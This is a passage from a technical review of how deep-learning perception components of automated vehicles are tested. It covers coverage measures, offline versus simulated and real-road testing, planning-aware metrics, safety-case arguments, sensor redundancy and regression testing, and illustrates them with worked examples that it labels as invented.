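Guo and colleagues describe three comparisons of such measures. Uncertainty did better than neuron coverage in two, from 2021 and 2022, and distance-based surprise coverage did better than both in the third, from 2024. Another measure did better than neuron coverage in all three, but which measure is best remains unsettled.

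Ranking frames by uncertainty can miss errors in object detection. If a detector gives a half-hidden pedestrian a confidence of 0.01, it is wrong but not uncertain, so the frame ends up at the bottom of the list. Surprise adequacy could still pick out the frame if the scene differs enough from the training data, because it uses the network's internal outputs.

The selected frames are hard cases, so they cannot be used to estimate the miss rate in ordinary driving. A team that can label 2,000 frames could choose the 1,000 highest-ranked frames to find weaknesses and 1,000 random ones to measure how often the detector fails.

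### Completeness without neurons

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when it combines measures that depend on the implementation with measures that do not. For a perception component, most of the evidence that testing is complete has to come from measures that do not depend on the implementation. Testers can show that every requirement has tests, that the test set contains enough independent scenes for each pair of conditions (t-way coverage), and that the tests expose deliberately flawed copies of the network. Structural coverage still applies as usual to the code before and after the network.

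Kim and colleagues describe input distribution coverage, which doesn't require experts to list conditions in advance. A second network compresses each image into a few learned features, and the tester counts which combinations of feature values occur. They report a strong correlation between this coverage and fault detection. However, a missing combination is harder to act on if the features have no names, because a developer can send a car out to record fog at dusk but not a high value of feature 7 with a low value of feature 12.

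No test set contains everything, so the argument also needs an estimate of what is still missing. Peleska's group, which derives its equivalence classes from a network's own layers, included a term for unseen classes. The Good–Turing estimate is simpler and works with descriptions that people can understand. If a team lists the most unusual object in each of 2,000 randomly chosen scenes, and 40 of these objects appear on the list only once, the chance that the next scene adds a new object is about 40/2,000, or 2%. The estimate applies only to the roads and seasons from which the team drew its scenes.

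None of this fully replaces unreached lines of code as a sign of unintended behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for confidence that an AI system has no unintended functions, but a network that reacts wrongly to one particular advertisement has no separate line of code for that reaction, so a tester will find it only by showing the network that advertisement or something close to it.

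## Do tests of the component predict behaviour on the road?

Even if a tester showed the network that advertisement, the result would be a wrong output for one image, which might or might not make the car brake. Most of the tests described so far are offline tests, in which the tester feeds stored images to a network and compares its outputs with a reference. In an online test, the network runs inside a vehicle or a driving simulator, so its outputs affect where the car goes and therefore what the camera captures next.

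Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The car needs 10 metres to stop once it brakes, and its software brakes after three detections in a row. A tester has a five-second recording of this scene, made while a human driver braked in time. Two detectors each miss the pedestrian in 10 of its 50 frames, so both have a recall of 80%. One misses the pedestrian in every fifth frame. In the car, it would trigger the brakes after about 0.3 seconds, and the car would stop 2 metres short of the pedestrian. The other misses the pedestrian in the first ten frames and detects them in the rest. It would trigger the brakes after 1.3 seconds, and the car would hit the pedestrian at 32 km/h.

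### The 2019 comparison

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often offline and online tests disagree. It tested two public networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, which turn camera images directly into a steering angle without detecting objects. A simulator generated 50 random scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was less than 2.5°, and the online test if the car it steered stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

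Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios that covered every pair of values of 32 attributes. The table gives the number of scenarios with each result:

| Network, year | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, 2019 | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
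| Chauffeur, 2019 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Autumn, 2021 | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur, 2021 | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda, 2021 | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline test was almost never stricter than the online test. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that add up. In one scenario, the steering-angle error stayed below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. At 30 km/h, a car heading 1° off the direction of its lane drifts 1.5 metres in about ten seconds.

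They also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which developers could trust the offline result and skip the simulation. They found no condition in which the two tests had more than a 71% probability of agreeing.

However, the networks failed between 80% and 92% of the online tests. A rule that always predicted failure would have matched the online results more often than the offline test did. The exact rates of disagreement may therefore not apply to a system that is nearly ready for the road.

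### A replication that disagreed

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison and found much better agreement. They objected that the earlier study averaged steering errors over a whole drive. A network that steers perfectly for 57 seconds and is then wrong by 20° for three seconds has an average error of 1°, so it passes. They also objected to the reference angles, which came from the simulator's autopilot. The autopilot stayed in its lane, so its drives produced none of the images that a drifting car's camera would record.

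The replication used only the last three seconds before the car left the road. For each frame in that window, the researchers found the most similar training image and used the human driver's steering angle for it as the reference. They compared 18 normal and 18 failing cases per network, first in a simulator and then with a radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track. Noise, blur, fog and other changes to the camera image caused the failures.

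| Network | Agreement in the simulator | Agreement on the small car |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 34 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Chauffeur | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

When Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole drives instead, as the original study had done, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

The replication shows that the steering errors behind a failure are visible in single frames. It doesn't show that an offline test would have predicted the failure, because the researchers needed the online test to find which three seconds to examine. The images from those seconds also exist only because the network had already steered the car towards the edge of the road, so a test set recorded by a careful human driver may contain no similar images.

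The dispute still gives developers a reason not to rely on averages in offline tests. They could report the worst three seconds of each drive for a steering network, and the longest run of misses on each pedestrian for a detector. The longest run of misses would have distinguished the two pedestrian detectors with 80% recall.

### From the simulator to the road

Most online tests take place in simulators, because failures on real roads are dangerous and expensive. Researchers call the difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart the reality gap. It can produce false confidence, when the system passes in simulation but fails on the road, or false alarms, when it fails only in simulation.

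*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 105 are about perception, with 56 on cameras, 23 on lidar, 10 on radar and 16 on combinations of sensors. A developer whose vehicle relies on radar therefore has much less research to draw on.

Of the 235 studies, 132 directly compare simulated results with matching real ones. Many studies use several measures. The output of sensors or perception components is compared in 107, for instance by detection rate or average precision, while 96 compare how the car drives and only 34 compare safety outcomes such as collisions. A study that compares only images cannot show whether the difference matters. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better image quality may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a tiny timing error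 can change the test result if the car is close to its braking limit.

A total of 179 studies try to reduce the gap, some with several remedies:

| Remedy | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add real equipment to the simulation | 56 | A real car reacts to virtual pedestrians |
| Generate or alter content | 41 | A network makes simulated images look like photographs |
| Model other road users | 29 | Simulated drivers learn from recorded traffic |
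| Reconstruct real events | 28 | Engineers rebuild a crash from recordings |
| Model the physics of sensors | 28 | Simulated lidar loses points in bad weather |
| Adapt driving software to a real vehicle | 13 | Engineers adjust a controller to the car's real steering |

These figures show what researchers have tried, not what works best. Fifteen studies that only propose a remedy have no substantive evaluation of it.

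### How often does a simulated pass hold?

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same tests on a small car and on its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. Three steering networks drove one lap at a time while software altered the camera images in one of 19 ways, at one of five strengths, giving 285 pairs of runs. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of the pairs, worse for the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

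The simulated passes matter most for safety. In 86 cases the car completed the simulated lap without leaving the road, but in 25 of them (29%) the physical car left it. Altered luminance was a particular problem, with one network completing 7 of 15 simulated laps without a failure but only 1 of 15 physical ones. Under deliberate attacks on the network, by contrast, the simulated car did worse than the physical car in 16 of 36 pairs and better in none.

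Stocco and colleagues also found a way to choose which simulated passes to check. They ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. Physically testing only the cases with above-median variation would have found 21 of the 25 failures with about half the runs. The four missed failures were all severe, with the car unable to return to the track.

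The 29% comes from one small car on one track without traffic, so it can't serve as an estimate for a pedestrian detector in a full-size vehicle. But the digital twin was a careful copy with a matching camera, so developers should not assume that a simulated city is closer to reality.

A lenient definition of agreement can hide differences between test results. Before their main experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues compared steering errors on real recordings and similar simulated ones, and called the results consistent if the average errors differed by no more than 2.5°. The pass limit was also 2.5°. Errors of 1° on real images and 3.4° on simulated ones would therefore count as consistent, although the network would pass the first test and fail the second.

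### When a class exists only as synthetic images

For some equivalence classes, developers may have no real images. Suppose they need to test whether a detector finds a child running out between parked cars in heavy snow, and they generate 299 images of such scenes. If the detector finds the child in every one, the usual calculation puts the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only to images from that generator. If its snow is easier to see through than real snow, another 10,000 images will have the same flaw. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly point out that repeated simulation runs reduce the uncertainty from chance but not from errors in the simulation model.

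The developers can get some idea of the error from a neighbouring class with real images. Suppose they have 200 recorded scenes of adults in heavy snow and generate a synthetic copy of each. These are invented results:

| | Found in the real image | Missed in the real image |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the synthetic image** | 180 | 12 |
| **Missed in the synthetic image** | 3 | 5 |

The detector missed 4% of the adults in the synthetic images and 8.5% in the real ones. Of the 192 adults it found in the synthetic images, it missed 12 (6%) in the real ones. It could therefore find every synthetic child and still miss several per cent of real children. The miss rate for real children could be higher still, because children are smaller than adults and the detector has less time to detect a running child. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public benchmarks with paired results like these.

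Making synthetic images look more realistic does not remove the need for real ones. In the 2023 replication, Stocco and colleagues used an image-translation network to turn 31 real driving sequences into simulator-style ones. With the original study's matching method, Autumn's steering errors on real and simulated images had differed strongly in 30 of the 31 sequences. With the translated images, they differed strongly in none. However, each translated image had a real original that fixed the position of the road, and there is no such original for the child in the snow.

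Failures on synthetic images are easier to use than passes. Once people have confirmed that an image is valid, as they must for generated boundary inputs, the developers can recreate the scene on a test track with a child-sized dummy. If the detector misses the dummy too, they have found a real weakness. If it detects the dummy, they still need dozens of varied runs before they can claim a low miss rate, and until then they should describe the class as untested on real data.

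### A missed pedestrian at 10 metres and one at 80

Online tests reveal which perception errors matter, but they take much longer than offline ones. Planning-aware metrics are meant to provide some of the same information from stored data by giving more weight to errors that would change how the car drives.

Recall counts a missed pedestrian 10 metres ahead the same as one 80 metres ahead. For a car that brakes at 5 m/s², the time left to detect each of them is very different:

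| Speed | Braking distance | Time left, pedestrian at 10 m | Time left, pedestrian at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m | 0.4 s | 8.8 s |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | None | 3.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 77 m | None | 0.1 s |

At 30 km/h, the nearer pedestrian is clearly the urgent one. At 100 km/h, after only two missed frames, the car can no longer brake in time to avoid hitting the farther pedestrian, so a weight that depends only on distance would be wrong.

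*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) lets a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, determine the weight. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and each time produces probabilities for what the car will do. The metric measures the difference as

*D* = Σ *p* · ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability of an action given the true objects, *q* is its probability given the detected ones, and the sum runs over all actions. In a simplified case at 30 km/h, the car can only brake or continue. Suppose that the planner brakes with a probability of 95% for a pedestrian at 10 metres, 5% for one at 80 metres, and 2% if it sees nobody. Missing the near pedestrian then gives

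*D* = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.02) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.98) = 3.5.

Missing the far one gives 0.016, so missing the near one counts more than 200 times as much. In the paper's experiments, people without special training agreed with the metric significantly more often than with existing detection metrics.

One objection is that the score depends on the planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) notes that a planner trained with perfect object positions may react differently from one tuned to a real, imperfect detector. The paper's own metric needs no planner and checks whether the error in the estimated distance to an object stays within a limit.

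A large change of plan is not always dangerous either. If a car can pass an obstacle safely on the left or the right, a small perception error may harmlessly switch it from one side to the other. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) criticises the 2020 metric for assuming that harm grows with the change in the planned path. For planners that give each option an explicit score, it proposes an alternative that takes into account how good or bad the new plan is.

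*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misses more directly. It evaluates only objects that are not hidden and that significantly affect the car's plan, with a safety margin of half a metre. It also compares the corners of the boxes instead of their centres, since a detector can place a lorry's centre correctly and still miss a corner that sticks out into the car's path. Its filter for hidden objects could leave out some of the pedestrians most at risk, as the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons can.

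It isn't clear that planning-aware metrics predict driving better than ordinary ones. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared offline scores of object detectors with results from a driving simulator. A metric based on changes in the planned path had a correlation of 0.78 with the overall driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Metrics based on mean average precision correlated considerably more strongly, and the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines several kinds of detection error, correlated most strongly. All the experiments used the same planner, so the ranking might change with another.

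These results support using ordinary offline scores to choose between detectors, but not to judge whether the chosen one is safe. A developer could choose a detector by its ordinary score, then rank its misses with a planning-aware metric and have people examine the most serious ones.

### Driving systems without a list of objects

All these metrics require a list of detected objects, which some newer systems do not provide. An end-to-end driving system learns the whole task, from sensor data to a planned path or steering command. Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Modular systems such as UniAD still produce detected objects and maps as intermediate outputs. The second kind has no explicit perception task. The third builds on vision-language models, and some of these systems also explain their decisions in words.

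Hawkins's requirement to find stop signs in 95% of frames cannot be tested in a system without a perception task, because no output shows whether the system found the sign. Recall, precision and the miss rate of an equivalence class are undefined for the same reason. Even in a modular system, good object lists are weaker evidence of how the vehicle will behave on the road if the planner also uses other internal information.

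One proposed answer is to probe the network. Developers train a small second network to read, for example, the positions of pedestrians from the first network's internal values, then test its output as they would test an ordinary detector's. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the system may not use it when it steers. The probe may also fail only because the second network is too simple. Written explanations have a similar weakness, since a system could produce the words "slowing for a pedestrian" when it is really reacting to the brake lights of the car ahead. Before using either as safety evidence, a developer would have to show that bad probe results or bad explanations correlate with bad driving.

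Another answer is to move the requirements and equivalence classes to the level of the driving scenario. *RBT4DNN* did this for single images by requiring that a network not accelerate within 10 metres of a vehicle. In a full scenario, the class might be "pedestrian crosses at night in rain", and the car passes if it stops at least a metre away.

The pass criterion should be based on the car's position or its distance from others, rather than on how closely its steering matches a human driver's. When Stocco and colleagues compared steering angles on the small car, the offline test wrongly reported a failure in 4 of 18 normal cases for Autumn and 5 of 18 for Chauffeur. In one of these cases, the car drove safely but the network started to turn left a few frames before the human did.

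A car can also pass a scenario for the wrong reason. If it slows down because of the rain, it may stop in time even if it reacts to the pedestrian only at the last moment. The tester can check this by running the same scenario without the pedestrian. If the car's speed is the same in both runs until it is 5 metres from the pedestrian's position, it probably did not react any earlier. This is a metamorphic test of the whole car, and it requires no access to the network's internals.

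Computing time is a manageable obstacle. The experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues took about 350 hours for 700 scenarios, or half an hour each. In the stop-sign example, 16 scenes are enough to cover all pairs of conditions. Running each scene 59 times with variations would take 472 hours at that rate, which is about 20 days on one computer, or less if several share the work.

However, scenario classes may not carry over from one network to another. In an intermediate step of their search for reliable conditions, Ul Haq and colleagues found that offline and online results on curved roads usually disagreed for Autumn but usually agreed for Chauffeur. The samples were small, but the difference is a good reason to repeat the online tests for each new network.

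There is also less evidence on how well simulated results for end-to-end systems hold on the road. Of the 235 studies Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 37 tested a complete driving system. Only eight of those systems were end-to-end, while the other 29 had separate modules.

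## How does the evidence enter a safety case?

By the time a driving system is ready for release, its developer has hundreds of results, such as coverage tables, miss rates, haze limits and simulated drives. A safety case links these results to the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its claims are statements about the system that could turn out to be false. Its evidence includes test reports, analyses and field data, and its arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

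### One branch of the tree

Consider a car that detects pedestrians with a camera and a lidar. One branch of its safety case might read as follows, with invented figures:

1. Claim: the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its ODD.
2. Argument: the developer has listed the ways in which the car could injure a pedestrian and has dealt with each. One of them is failing to brake for a person in the car's path.
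3. Claim: at night in rain, the car fails to detect such a person in time in at most one encounter in 5,000.
4. Argument: the camera detector and the lidar detector each miss at most one person in 100, they rarely miss the same person, and either can trigger the brakes.
5. Evidence: test results for each detector, and a count of the people whom both missed.

This branch would fail if the developer had overlooked a hazard, even if every detector had flawless results. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) therefore identifies six points at which an argument about a learned component needs extra support. Two concern the whole vehicle: whether the assumptions about the ODD and the neighbouring components hold, and whether the performance required of the network is enough to keep the vehicle safe. The other four concern the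 training process, the training data, the test data and the test results. Better test design helps mainly with the last two.

### From a test score to a claim

Burton and colleagues write the step from results to claim as an implication. In simplified form,

*E*(*s*) > *target* ⇒ *P*(*G*) > *required performance*.

Here *E*(*s*) is the share of tests passed on a sample *s*, and *P*(*G*) is the probability that the detector does what it should on any input that meets the stated assumptions. For example, if the detector finds enough of the half-hidden pedestrians in the test set, it will find enough of those on the road.

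That implication has no mathematical guarantee, so the developer has to show that the sample can reveal the faults that matter, that it represents the domain, that the score correlates with real performance, and that the result extends to unidentified causes of failure. Burton and colleagues consider ordinary test datasets weak on several of these points. Such datasets probably share the training data's biases, may lack rare critical cases, and can hide a systematic flaw behind a good average. Their advantage is that any failure they expose occurs on realistic input.

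In an experiment that illustrates the problem, researchers trained a network on CityPersons and looked for feature maps (grids of values inside the network) that respond to people's legs. They covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images. The ten feature maps they report were active in 80 to 85% of cases with the legs visible, but in only 5 to 25% with the legs covered.

A test set of "partly hidden pedestrians" might mostly contain people behind parked cars, whose legs are hidden, or people under umbrellas, whose heads are hidden. Since parts of the network depend on legs, a good score on one group is weak evidence about the other. The experiment measured activity inside the network, not missed pedestrians, so it shows where to look for a weakness but does not prove that one exists. Burton and colleagues conclude that every evaluation technique has limits and that a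 convincing safety case needs a combination of techniques.

### Separate test sets for separate claims

The adapted classical techniques produce different kinds of test set, and each can support a different claim:

| Claim | Suitable test set | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the domain | Scenes for every pair of listed conditions | Conditions that nobody listed |
| The miss rate at night in rain is below 1% | A random sample of independent encounters at night in rain | Small groups of people within the sample |
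| The detector works down to a visibility of 100 metres | Scenes with gradually thickening fog | Fog combined with dusk or glare |
| Known failures no longer occur | A fixed list of past failures and expected hazards | Failures that nobody has seen or guessed |

These sets cannot replace one another, because past failures overstate the ordinary miss rate and a random sample contains few rare cases.

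Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues at Bosch (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, which describes eight kinds of test set. The ordinary machine-learning test set measures average performance. Five others contain, respectively, rare real scenes, known vision hazards, artificially disturbed images, images from a different camera, and sequences that show whether detections stay consistent over time. The last two use simulation, one to vary conditions across the whole domain and the other to search for critical situations while the network is driving.

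They judge that the ordinary test set addresses none of the safety concerns they examined, which include brittleness and unknown behaviour in critical cases, although all further analysis builds on it. They also require the network to meet the acceptance criteria on each set separately. Suppose a detector finds 99% of 9,000 pedestrians in ordinary scenes and 60% of 1,000 in scenes with known hazards. The pooled rate is 95.1%, which would satisfy a 95% requirement even though the detector missed 400 pedestrians in the scenes with known hazards.

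The criteria have to come from the vehicle. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, points out that machine-learning researchers usually compare a new method with existing ones on a benchmark. The method with the best score may still not be good enough, while one with a lower average score may be safe. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, proposes metrics that count only misperceptions that could lead to a particular hazard in a particular context.

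### Dividing up the acceptable risk

A target such as one miss in 5,000 encounters has to follow from the risk society will accept. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW set such targets for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The system must cause fewer injuries than human drivers do, with a safety margin. The paper notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned such a criterion into targets for the AI component.

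Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, developed a method for this step at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. It breaks the acceptable risk down into targets for each learned component in the perception system and splits the inputs into small regions of the ODD, called μODDs. Because nobody can test every region fully, the method distributes the testing effort according to the risk in each.

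For an invented example, suppose a car may cause at most ten severe injuries to pedestrians in 100 million hours of driving. The developer divides the ODD into three regions and gives each a share of the ten. An encounter is any situation in which the car has to brake for a pedestrian, and a miss means that the car does not detect the person in time. The figures are for 100 million hours:

| Region | Encounters | Misses that cause a severe injury | Severe injuries allowed | Misses allowed |
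|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 2,000,000 | 5% | 4 | 80 (1 in 25,000) |
| Night, dry | 400,000 | 10% | 4 | 40 (1 in 10,000) |
| Night, rain | 50,000 | 20% | 2 | 10 (1 in 5,000) |

The strictest target applies by day, when detection is easiest, because the car meets many more pedestrians then. Night-time rain accounts for 2% of the encounters but a fifth of the permitted injuries, so it should get far more than 2% of the tests.

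Testing the complete car against these targets is impractical. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one in 5,000 encounters takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter every 2,000 hours, that means 30 million hours of driving for the smallest region alone. Berk et al. (2018) call this the "approval trap" and propose to avoid it by describing how the system works and calculating its reliability from that of its sensors. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle et al., 2022) likewise links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle.

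### What if both sensors miss the same person?

The car in the example has two detectors, and it brakes if either reports a pedestrian. If each misses 1% of people at night in rain and their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 1 encounter in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), which is twice as good as the target. Showing that each detector misses at most 1% takes about 300 encounters without a miss, and the same encounters can be used to test both.

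Werling and colleagues give a similar example with three sensors, at least two of which must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors have zero, one and two misses respectively. To allow for the limited data, the miss rate for each sensor is estimated as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system would take about 100 times as many encounters. The rule also prevents a single false detection from triggering the brakes, which the car in the invented example cannot do.

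All this depends on independence. Suppose that one in ten encounters at night in rain happens during a downpour, that each detector misses 10% of people in downpours, and that neither misses anyone otherwise. Each still misses 1% overall, but the combined result is very different:

| How the misses are related | Both detectors miss | Severe injuries in 100 million hours (2 allowed) |
|---|---|---|
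| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Only in downpours, and independent there | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Always the same people | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The two detectors' separate miss rates are identical in all three rows. In the downpour case, this small region alone would use up the injury allowance for the entire ODD.

Different sensors often fail for the same reason. The camera and lidar detectors tested on nuScenes missed the same pedestrians more often than they would if their errors were independent. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background. Rain can shorten the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle while lengthening the distance the car needs to stop. Berk et al. (2017) include dependent errors in their reliability assessment and study the effect of these errors in a synthetic case.

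A developer can reduce the problem by splitting the data wherever a shared cause is known, as Werling and colleagues recommend. About 300 encounters in downpours would produce some 30 misses per detector, which would be obvious. A mixed sample of 300 encounters at night in rain would contain only about three misses per detector and probably no double misses. Splitting the data does not help with causes that nobody has thought of.

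Errors can also be dependent across frames, as when a branch or low sun hides a stop sign for the vehicle's whole approach. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) explicitly lists independence over time among its assumptions. A safety case should also state this assumption and add evidence for it.

### What covers the gaps in testing?

Every test set will miss some situations, so the car also needs protection while driving. A runtime monitor checks whether the perception component is still operating in conditions it can handle. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) addresses the problem that the standards assume complete requirements, which such components lack. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts from a hazard analysis of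 automated parking to identify which conditions, such as poor visibility, a monitor should take into account.

Monitors also have errors. One monitor in Gauerhof's dissertation compresses an image, reconstructs it, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. Gauerhof and a co-author tested it on handwritten digits by leaving one digit out of the training data and treating it as the anomaly. It did well overall, but it was worse than random guessing when the missing digit was 1, because a single vertical stroke also occurs in 7 and 9. A monitor of street scenes could miss an unfamiliar object made up of familiar parts in the same way.

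False alarms matter too, because at ten frames per second a monitor that wrongly rejects one frame in 1,000 raises 36 of them an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces that number but delays the response. The monitor also needs computing time, so *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors* tunes the monitor and the object detector together to minimise the total risk without using more computing resources.

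Field data can reveal wrong assumptions after release. Suppose 10,000 of the cars in the example each drive 500 hours a year. At the target rate, they would cause one severe injury to a pedestrian every two years, which is too few to confirm the target soon. But they would also have 2,500 encounters a year at night in rain, and in about 25 of these the lidar should detect someone the camera missed. If there were 100 such cases a year instead, the developer would know within months that the camera was worse than the tests suggested. The developer cannot use this comparison to count the people both sensors miss. If the misses were independent, there would be one such case every four years, or two or three a year in the downpour example, but the developer would have to learn of them by other means, such as a collision report.

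Werling and colleagues describe a round-the-clock team that examines emergency stops across the fleet. If unexpected incidents cluster on one stretch of road, the company switches the system off there.

Restricting the ODD is often the most effective measure. Excluding rain at night would remove a row from the risk table and all its tests, provided the car reliably recognises rain. Werling and colleagues add that if human drivers have fewer accidents in the smaller ODD, a system that has to be safer than they are faces a stricter target.

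### Retraining and regression tests

In ordinary software, regression testing checks that a change has not broken anything that used to work. A programmer can identify the functions that depend on the changed line, rerun their tests, and keep the results for the rest. Retraining changes the whole network, so it invalidates all earlier results for that network, including the miss rate in each region, the haze limits and the measured overlap with the other sensor's misses. Tests of the surrounding code and checks on the data remain valid if the code and data they cover have not changed.

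Retraining is also routine. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that if a model performs poorly in part of the ODD, such as at night or in snow, the team can select more samples from those conditions. In 2018, Berk et al. listed modelling changes and updates as future work.

Each new software version needs new test results, but developers can reuse the test inputs. Werling and colleagues record sensor data and the true positions of objects on test tracks, then replay the recordings through each new version. Developers therefore do not have to repeat every drive, though a new camera would make the old recordings much less useful. Gauerhof proposes explicit links between requirements, data, models and test results, which would help developers find the claims they need to re-examine for a new version.

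Comparing total scores is not enough. Suppose the old version misses 300 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 250:

| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds** | 9,610 | 90 |
| **Old version misses** | 140 | 160 |

The new version is better overall, but it misses 90 people whom the old one found. If 40 of them use wheelchairs, the developer should not release it. A regression test for a learned component therefore has to compare the versions person by person, report the miss rate for every class again, and block the release if any case on the list of critical scenes fails.

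Differential testing extends this comparison to recordings without labels. Abrecht and colleagues describe it as running several versions of a function on the same input and looking for disagreements. Annotators need to examine only the images on which the old and new networks differ. A disagreement does not show which version is wrong, and the method cannot find people that both versions miss.

Repeated testing also creates a statistical problem. If a team trains 20 versions that all miss 5% of pedestrians, and tests each on 59 new encounters, the chance that at least one version has no misses is about 63%. It would be misleading to present that version's result as evidence for a miss rate below 5%. The chosen version therefore needs a fresh test set, and developers have to replace any test images they move into the training data.

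### How much weight can component tests bear?

BMW's experience suggests that adapted test design and statistics can contribute a great deal to a safety case. Werling and colleagues state that their framework underpinned the regulatory approval of BMW's traffic-jam system. They choose test conditions systematically, estimate component failures from recorded data and experiments on a test track, and use simulation to calculate how often those failures would injure someone. They found the statistical methods largely applicable whether or not a component uses machine learning.

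Burton and colleagues found weaknesses in test datasets, which give reason to doubt that component tests could be the main evidence in a safety case. Component tests also cannot find a hazard missing from the analysis, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that can be said to identify every hazard.

The disagreement narrows once a safety case includes the component's required failure rate. A few hundred well-chosen encounters can support a miss rate of 1% in a defined region. In the invented example, if the car relied on a single camera detector, that detector could miss at most one encounter in 25,000 by day, and supporting that rate would take about 75,000 independent encounters without a miss. Component tests can therefore support much of the safety argument only if the rest of the vehicle tolerates fairly frequent misses, and the evidence for that tolerance has to come from other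 sources.

A worked example from Werling and colleagues, with simplified numbers, uses both kinds of evidence. In a traffic jam, a vehicle from the next lane partly blocks the automated car's path. A simulation based on measured detection distances and other data put the rate of severe injuries at about seven times the limit for the entire system. Werling and colleagues traced most of this risk to the car's own speed, which shortened the detection distances and lengthened the braking distance. To solve this, they added a rule that limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes.
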